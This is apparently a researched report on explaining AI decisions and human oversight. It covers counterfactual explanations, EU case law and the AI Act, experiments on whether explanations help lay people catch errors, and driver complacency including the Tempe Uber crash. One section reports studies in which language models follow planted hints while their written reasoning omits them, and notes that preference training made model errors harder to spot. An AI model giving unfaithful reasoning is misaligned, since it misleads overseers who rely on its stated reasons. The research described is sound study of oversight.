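With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets S, so the software estimates the values from a sample of them. Garouani and colleagues cite work on how hard the exact calculation is, even for fairly simple models, and report that many organisations have struggled to explain single outputs quickly. A loan officer can wait for the computer to finish, but Ruth can't, and even an instant chart of Shapley values would take her eyes off the road.

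### The loan would have been granted if...

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the outcome. The software looks for an imaginary applicant x′ who is as similar as possible to the real applicant x but gets a different decision:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to risk(x′) ≤ 30%

For Ruth the answer might be, "The bank would have granted the loan if you had made two late payments instead of three." Anyone with access to the network can check this by running it on the altered file. Unlike a LIME explanation, the statement contains no approximation, and a layperson can understand it without knowing what a weight is. The loan officer can also see from it that the late payments are worth checking, because the decision changes if one of the three is a clerical error.

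Many different counterfactuals can be true at once. Perhaps the bank would also have granted the loan if Ruth had owed $3,000 less. Whether the software mentions the debt or the late payment depends on how its designers chose to measure distance, and a bank could choose the measure that produces the least embarrassing answer. Ruth cannot undo a late payment but may be able to pay off debt, so a helpful tool would look only for changes she can make. Even that advice may be out of date if the bank retrains its network before she applies again. A counterfactual also doesn't show why the line falls between two late payments and three, or whether it should. Garouani and colleagues think counterfactuals show promise for users but still do little to help the developers who have to repair a model.

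In a car, this kind of explanation would probably be most useful after a crash. A finding that Ruth's car would have braked if Paul's bicycle had carried a light would help an investigator and might help Paul's lawyer more.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A supervisor can read this reasoning without special software. It can also help produce the answer, because the model generates each word from all the words before it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful, meaning true to how the model reached its answer, when the model needs it to do the task well. The paper also cites evidence that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

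*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two properties that a supervisor would want in a model's reasoning. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, and complete if someone who has read it would learn little more about the answer from the original prompt. Researchers can expose incomplete reasoning by adding a misleading hint to a question. In a typical failure, the model switches to the hinted answer, but its reasoning barely changes and never mentions the hint.

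In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) ran a test of this kind on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He paired 498 exam questions with hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and found 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. He then searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
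|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |

In more than half of these cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, so a user who saw only the answer would have had no sign of it. This share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Answers usually mentioned the hint when the model had followed a professor's opinion, but much less often when it had followed a leaked key.

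These percentages describe cases in which a hint had already misled the model, so they are not error rates for ordinary use. Young's method is also crude, because its search can count a mention of a "source" or "pattern" that doesn't acknowledge relying on one, and can miss acknowledgements that are worded differently. *Lie to Me* (2026) shows how much the scoring method matters. Two ways of classifying the reasoning in one study put the share of faithful cases at 69.7% and 82.6%. The models ranked much the same either way, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than any single figure.

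Models that reason at length do seem to be an improvement. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found them generally more faithful than other models, though not entirely so. Even without a planted hint, a model may give the same answer to two questions that contradict each other and justify it differently each time, which is a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

For a supervisor, stated reasons are more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If a shop's chatbot refuses a refund and its reasoning mentions a policy that the shop abolished last year, the owner has found a mistake. If the reasoning looks flawless, something it leaves out may still have driven the refusal. Fluent prose can hide such an omission. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment in which longer explanations raised people's confidence without making them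 better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

European law already gives some people a right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what it must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator had refused a woman known as CK a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked how the company had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and withheld the rest as a trade secret. The score it sent her showed very good credit, although the actual assessment had apparently treated her as unable to afford the contract.

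An Austrian court found that the company had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When CK tried to enforce that decision, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

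The Court of Justice took a different view of what makes an explanation useful. It held that a person in CK's position can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining this. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual.

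The words "actually applied" may be a problem for the other methods. A counterfactual is true of the model itself, but LIME describes a second model that resembles the first near one case. A company that presented LIME's weights as its procedure would be describing something it had not applied. The court did not discuss particular tools, so national courts will have to decide how much approximation the law allows.

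A company can no longer withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. The ruling rejects an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a business secret.

This right exists so that the person affected can contest a decision. It does not directly help the person supervising the system, and it covers only decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. An applicant keeps the right when an officer merely signs off on the score, but may lose it when the officer really makes the decision.

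### The supervisor in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, directly addresses the role of the human supervisor. Its requirements for supervision apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some credit scoring and software that sorts job applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what a maker must tell the company that deploys such a system. Much of this information concerns the system's performance. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could lower it and any foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output, but the article does not require an explanation for every output.

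Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker must design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output too readily. For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as face recognition cameras, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border work.

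Article 14 therefore gives the supervisor information and control, but it does not make her liable when something goes wrong. Its duties fall mainly on the maker. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of over-reliance, and points out that a duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce. An officer with 80 files to clear by five o'clock may know about automation bias and still accept every recommendation.

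These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Technical standards and the national bodies that must check compliance were both late. Most systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

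The amendment also weakened the requirement that supervisors be informed. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, companies previously had to take measures to ensure that staff who use AI understood it sufficiently. Now they need only help staff develop that understanding, without having to guarantee any particular level.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person harmed by a decision that a high-risk system contributed to has the right to ask the deploying company to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output, so it could help a loan applicant even when a loan officer really did make the decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The Omnibus kept its starting date of 2 August 2026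 but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and it is unclear how useful Article 86 will be before those rules apply.

This gives Ruth little help as a driver. The Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle legislation, and its definition of a deployer, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The law firm Steptoe notes that Article 86 also excludes safety components used in managing road traffic. Although a woman refused a €10 phone contract by a computer can demand to know why, a driver who must supervise her car every second has no comparable right to learn why it failed to brake.

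## Do explanations help lay people catch errors?

A supervisor who has to answer for a system's mistakes must first notice them. Researchers have tested whether explanations help, usually by paying members of the public to solve small problems with advice from an AI. The researchers know the right answers and control how often the advice is wrong, so they can compare how often people notice wrong advice when they see an explanation and when they see only the advice.

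### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Some experiments ask people to rate their trust in the system. Others measure agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the system's. Neither measure shows whether people can tell a right output from a wrong one. A user who accepts every output has perfect agreement but catches no errors. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they replace wrong advice with the right answer (the recovery rate).

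Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 students visual puzzles in three stages. The students got 37.0% right working alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

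People also misjudge how well they have done. In experiments reported by Koch, people who used a language model on reasoning problems from the American law school entrance test scored about three points above the norm but overestimated their scores by about four points. An operator's feeling that she controls the system is therefore weak evidence that she does.

### When a supervisor improves on the system

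Let p be the system's accuracy, a the share of its correct outputs that the user accepts, and r the recovery rate. If each case has one right answer, a user who rejects a correct output ends up wrong, so

joint accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

The system alone has accuracy p. The pair does better when p·a + (1 − p)·r is greater than p, which rearranges to

(1 − p)·r > p·(1 − a)

The left side is the share of cases in which the user corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which she replaces a correct output with a wrong one. If a loan officer accepts 95% of correct outputs and corrects half of the wrong ones, how much she helps depends heavily on how accurate the system already is.

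| System's accuracy | Errors repaired per 10,000 files | Correct outputs spoiled per 10,000 files | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2,000 | 300 | 77.0% |
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 90.5% |
| 99% | 50 | 495 | 94.55% |

The same officer greatly improves the weakest system but makes the best one worse. But the formula gives all mistakes equal weight. With the 99% system, she spoils about ten correct outputs for each error she fixes. Her review is still worthwhile if an uncaught error does more than ten times as much harm as a needless correction. That could be true when a car fails to detect a cyclist, since braking unnecessarily usually does much less harm.

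If an AI is much more accurate than its users, an explanation can raise their joint accuracy just by making them accept more of its advice. In one earlier experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0% and the two together 74.6%. People would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern throughout the studies they reviewed and concluded that a fair test needs an AI about as accurate as its users.

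### Visible weights and highlighted words

One of the largest experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), tested readable models. In it, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs. Half of the people given each version could see the weights, while the rest saw only the predicted price. The two versions predicted almost the same prices.

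People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model with its weights hidden, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted an implausibly high price. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not.

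The researchers repeated the experiment with prices at a tenth of the New York level and got the same result. They suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. In a later experiment they added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. People who saw the weights were also better at correcting the model when they had written down their own estimates first.

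Bansal and colleagues tested after-the-fact explanations on 1,626 people, who judged beer reviews, judged book reviews or answered law school test questions. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time. With the highlights added, accuracy was 88%, not a statistically significant difference.

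On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right and mislead them when it was wrong. The pattern was reversed on book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there. The researchers also tried highlighting the case for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with doubtful advice but did not significantly raise their accuracy. A person who suspects an answer is wrong may still not know the right one, especially on a law question with four options.

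### Making people think first

One possible reason for these disappointing results, according to psychologists, is that people form a general opinion of the AI and follow it instead of weighing each explanation on its merits. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to interrupt this habit with cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. People had to give their own answer first in one version, wait 30 seconds in another, and ask to see the advice in a third.

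The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. The table shows how often people identified it.

| What people saw | All meals | Meals on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Advice with an explanation and cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

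When the AI was wrong, people with plain explanations almost never found the right ingredient, although about half of the people without an AI did. The AI had failed to recognise the ingredient, and people could see this on the screen because its list of what was on the plate left the ingredient out. No group saw advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

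Cognitive forcing more than tripled the recovery rate but hardly changed overall accuracy. With p at 75%, the formula and these figures imply that people accepted about 67% of correct advice with forcing, down from 72% without it. That drop, on the three-quarters of meals where the advice was correct, cancelled most of the gain on the rest. Either group would have identified more ingredients by accepting every suggestion.

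People also gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could easily choose one that makes errors harder to catch. Forcing helped people more if they enjoyed demanding thought.

### When checking costs less than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think that earlier researchers drew too gloomy a conclusion. On their account, over-reliance is partly a choice about effort. Put simply, a person checks an output when

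chance that it is wrong × cost of an uncaught error > effort of checking

If following an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, the explanation gives people no new reason to check the AI's answer. In many earlier experiments, both took similar effort. For instance, judging a short review takes about as long as reading it with highlights.

The researchers tested this by asking people which of a maze's four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path ran through a wall. The drawn path made no difference to over-reliance on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it on mazes of 50 by 50, which take much longer to solve.

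Further experiments, which brought the total to 731 people, supported the same account. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to follow, such as a line on the maze instead of a written list of turns. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money.

These explanations were unusual in that anyone who traced the path could see the mistake. LIME weights show no such visible error, and the weights behind a bad loan decision can look just as reasonable as those behind a good one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the output, and that for most tasks no kind of explanation makes verification easy.

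The chance of error matters as well as the effort, and people seem to learn it imperfectly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, then bid for the chance to use it on a task that paid 50 cents for success. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, while each attempt would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents if the failure rates had stayed the same. The bids therefore fell much less than the AI's apparent value, though people may also have doubted their own skill at instructing it. Whether the failures came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

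### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain an answer in ordinary prose, so a lay operator doesn't have to interpret their weights. But *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) reports that people tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations also made people more confident. Explanations reworded to reflect the model's internal confidence brought people's confidence closer to the model's and made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

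Cohen and colleagues compared several kinds of support in two larger experiments, one with visual puzzles and one with law school test questions. They chose the problems so that the AI was right on exactly six out of ten. The last column below comes from setting p to 60% in the formula.

| Task | Support | Correct advice accepted | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Answer and written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
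| Visual puzzles | Answer and probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions | Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law questions | Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law questions | Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law questions | Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students who saw probabilities recovered from 30 of 80 errors, while those who read explanations recovered from 13 of 80. This comparison rests on little data, since each group had only 20 students, who each faced four wrong answers. Neither recovery (p = 0.055) nor accuracy differed significantly across the forms of support. The two groups also faced different mistakes, because the advice came from a language model for the written explanations and a specialised network for the probabilities.

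On the law questions, the ranking was reversed and the result was much clearer. People who read the language model's explanations had the highest recovery rate and accepted the most correct advice. They were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to beat the AI's 60% accuracy. The probabilities were less useful here because the model often gave wrong answers a very high probability. Even the group that read explanations left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

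A written argument may suit a verbal problem because the reader can compare each step with the question. The reader has to translate a written description of a visual pattern back into shapes before using it. But the two experiments also differed in their models and in the quality of the explanations, so they cannot isolate the reason.

The researchers also calculated how accurate the answers would have been under a rule that took the AI's answer to a puzzle whenever its most probable option was far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the student's. In the group that saw probabilities, the rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. No students worked under this rule, but the calculation suggests that people lost a good deal of accuracy by choosing badly when to intervene.

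### Putting the evidence on the screen

An AI can also show users the documents it relied on. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation. Everyone could open two source documents on the same screen before choosing to use the verdict or do more research.

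People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They used 39% of the wrong verdicts when given reasons for the verdict, 32% when given reasons for uncertainty and 36% when given no explanation. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Without explanations, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got explanations. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without noticeably changing how often people used wrong verdicts.

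Of all participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier experiments that offered links to outside pages, 10% to 28% of people clicked. Making evidence easier to access may therefore encourage people to check it, though the tasks also differed in other ways. All three groups had the documents, so the experiment cannot show that evidence reduces over-reliance. Choosing to do more research also doesn't count as recovery, since the person might still reach the wrong conclusion.

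Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints this experiment as its study of how people use explanations and evidence, so it adds no independent test of the question.

### Measuring whether errors are easy to spot

Companies routinely publish their models' accuracy, but seldom how easily users can spot the errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this called error verifiability. A reader first judges whether an answer is right without seeing the model's justification. The researchers then sort the answers into four groups.

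| | Judged correctly without the justification | Misjudged without the justification |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | v₁ | v₂ |
| The answer is wrong | v₃ | v₄ |

Each v is the share of that group that a reader judges correctly with the justification available. The score is their average:

error verifiability = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

If a model is right 90% of the time and a reader accepts every answer, she judges 90% of the answers correctly. But her score on this measure is only 0.5, because she judges every right answer correctly and every wrong one incorrectly. A model scores well only if its justifications help readers reject errors as well as accept correct answers.

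Greater accuracy did not make a model's answers easier to verify. Later stages of training raised one small model's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 56 percentage points but left its verifiability roughly unchanged. One of those stages, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer, made errors harder to spot. Of the wrong answers that had fooled readers at first, the share they recognised as wrong after reading the justification fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Among seven models, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores. If a company switches to a more accurate model, its supervisors may have fewer errors to catch but find those errors harder to spot.

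Most of the readers in this research were language models. The researchers checked them against 19 students, who judged mathematics answers correctly 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. These students had passed a placement test and could often work out the answer themselves, so their results are weak evidence about people who cannot follow the mathematics.

Rewriting justifications in a simpler or more orderly style gave no consistent improvement. Adding information worked better. On mathematics, pointing out where other attempts at the same problem disagreed raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim raised it by 0.03 to 0.09. Wording low-confidence answers more cautiously had little effect, because the models often failed to detect their own errors. This result and Smyth's, which seem to conflict, are compatible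 if cautious wording helps only when the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

### How well the cost of checking explains the results

Much of this evidence fits the idea that explanations help when checking an answer takes less work than redoing the task. Explanations helped with the largest mazes, which were slow to solve but quick to check. An argument about a hard law question probably saves work too, since a reader can test its steps without finding them. The mathematics students could judge many answers unaided, and justifications did not help them.

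It fits the meal task less well. People could have compared the photograph with the list of ingredients in seconds, yet with plain explanations they almost never found the error. Those who had to pause or answer first found it much more often, so the necessary information was available. People may have skipped this easy check because the small payment didn't seem worth even a few seconds of effort, or because they had stopped asking whether the advice was right.

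The apartment experiment shows that an explanation can also make the wrong thing easy to check. Anyone could confirm that the model had correctly multiplied three bathrooms by $350,000, but the weights didn't help people see that it shouldn't have applied the same price per bathroom to such an odd apartment. The note about the unusual layout helped because it directed people's attention to the apartment itself. A displayed probability, when it is reliable, can also direct attention by showing users which answers to check carefully, though it doesn't make any single answer easier to verify.

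A loan officer can easily check an explanation that cites a late payment by looking it up in the bank's records, if she has the time and a reason to bother. Ruth, however, can find out whether her car has missed a cyclist only by watching the road, which is the task she hoped to share with the car.

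## Can a lay driver supervise a system that is nearly always right?

The AI in those experiments was typically wrong between one time in six and one time in two, so people encountered an error within minutes. A driver using driver assistance may go months without a dangerous error, and then has a few seconds to notice it and act.

### Why better automation is harder to supervise

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch the automation and deal with whatever they could not automate. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to both jobs. Even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Manual skills also fade without use, and the operator has to take over when something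 has gone wrong and she needs more skill than usual.

Later researchers used the term automation complacency for the drop in performance when a person monitors an automated system too little. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, summarises this research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Drawing on a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, the NTSB describes complacency as paying too little attention to a system and its output, typically because the system seldom fails. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. Complacency is weaker in simple tasks, and people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

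Complacency reduces the benefit of a better system. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 miles and its driver misses one mistake in ten. An uncorrected mistake then happens once in 10,000 miles. The maker improves the car until it makes a mistake only once in 10,000 miles, which is about a year's driving for many people. If the driver now misses half of the mistakes, an uncorrected one happens once in 20,000 miles. The improvement cuts the car's mistakes by 90% but uncorrected mistakes by only half. A maker that assumed the driver would still catch nine mistakes in ten would expect one uncorrected mistake in 100,000 miles, and would underestimate their rate by a factor of five.

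In this example the better car is still safer. Even if the driver stopped watching altogether, uncorrected mistakes would be no more common than before. But it is dangerous to rely on a driver whose attention has declined, especially if the maker drops other protections because she is there.

### The distance a car covers during a takeover

A car travelling at 70 miles per hour (113 km/h) covers about 31 metres every second. If the driver starts to brake after t seconds, the distance the car needs to stop is

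distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. With hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, the second term is about 70 metres.

| Time before the driver brakes | Distance covered in that time | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 31 m | 101 m |
| 2 seconds | 63 m | 133 m |
| 4 seconds | 125 m | 195 m |
| 8 seconds | 250 m | 320 m |

If an alert driver needs two seconds to react and a driver holding a phone needs four, a car at motorway speed travels more than 60 metres further before the distracted driver reacts.

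*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the broadest evidence on what lengthens the delay, combining the results of 129 studies. Drivers took longer on average when holding a device or doing another task that needed their eyes. They were faster when the situation was urgent and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration instead of only on a screen. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers who had already been through a takeover in the same experiment also responded faster, which is a problem for real driving because drivers get less practice as the car improves.

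Averages like these can make a takeover look safer than it is. In their slides on the same research, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the mean and that collisions come from these outliers. The spread of times also grew with the average, so a situation that slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more. Liang (2025) says the meta-analysis also found that drivers with more time available take over more slowly but better. According to Martens and Zhang, however, it measured only the time, so the claim about quality needs other support.

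Most of this research concerns drivers who receive a takeover request. A car with conditional automation must issue one, and laws differ on what follows if the driver misses it. With driver assistance there may be no request, because the car cannot warn of an obstacle it has failed to recognise, and the driver will not react until they happen to look up.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

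| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
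| 1.5 | The software again sees an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The software sees a bicycle directly in its path and recognises an emergency, but holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Its sensors had detected her in good time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. As a result, it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators for such crossings and they encountered them routinely.

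Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, Uber relied on the operator, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not use it just to soften the impact.

The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. The car's own braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, got a similar result with a real car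 of the same model and a moving dummy.

Vasquez was hardly a lay operator. She had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven this route 73 times with the software in control. Yet while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Just before the crash, she looked down for about five seconds, then looked up one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash.

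Streaming television while supervising the car was plain misconduct, so the case may reveal little about drivers who try to pay attention. The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but one crash cannot establish what caused that distraction. Uber's records suggest that the problem went beyond one person. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it seldom checked recordings from the driver-facing cameras. In autumn 2017 it also removed the second employee from each car, who might have noticed a hazard or discouraged the driver from using a phone.

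The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Its findings do not determine liability, and federal law bars its reports from civil trials for damages.

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. Prosecutors declined to criminally charge the company, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program on her work phone, while the television programme was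 playing on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

The law journal article raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. An attentive driver had at least two seconds, so an instant response was not strictly necessary. But the job required her to keep watching the car shift after shift, even though she seldom had to intervene.

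### Driver assistance on ordinary roads

Vasquez was an employee testing a prototype, but owners behave similarly in the cars they buy. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites numerous studies in which drivers did more things unrelated to driving with driver assistance on than when driving manually. They handled phones and other devices more and looked away from the road for longer at a time. One study found considerably more of this behavior with a later generation of one maker's system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with an earlier generation.

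The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed owners of cars from three manufacturers. In all three groups, owners said they were more likely to do other things while driver assistance was on, and believed this was safer than doing them while driving manually. The share who were comfortable treating the system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across manufacturers. The gap suggests that design and marketing affect how drivers understand their duty to supervise.

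The system may not have caused all of the difference in these comparisons, because people choose when to switch it on and may do so on easy roads or when they already want to use a phone. Findings on mental workload are less consistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that only some studies found that driver assistance leaves drivers with an unsuitable workload.

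In 2024 the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. It is therefore unclear whether it prevents more crashes than the added distraction causes. The effect of partial automation is hard to isolate because cars that have it usually also have automatic emergency braking.

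In testimony to Congress, Brooks (2026), director of the campaign group Center for Auto Safety, said that Level 2 systems had played a part in significantly more deaths over the past decade than Levels 3, 4 and 5 combined. But far more cars have Level 2 systems, so this count doesn't show which level is more dangerous per mile. The official American count is also incomplete, because carmakers must report certain crashes but may never hear of some of them. Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks after it happened, when the driver posted about it on an online forum.

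### How a car measures attention

One of the two main ways a car can monitor its driver is with a torque sensor, which measures the twisting force her hands apply to the steering wheel. If the sensor detects no force for a set time, the car warns her. The sensor doesn't track her eyes, so she can avoid the warning while reading a message. Some drivers have fooled such sensors by hanging a weight on the wheel. The sensor can also fail to detect a careful driver whose hands rest on the wheel without turning it.

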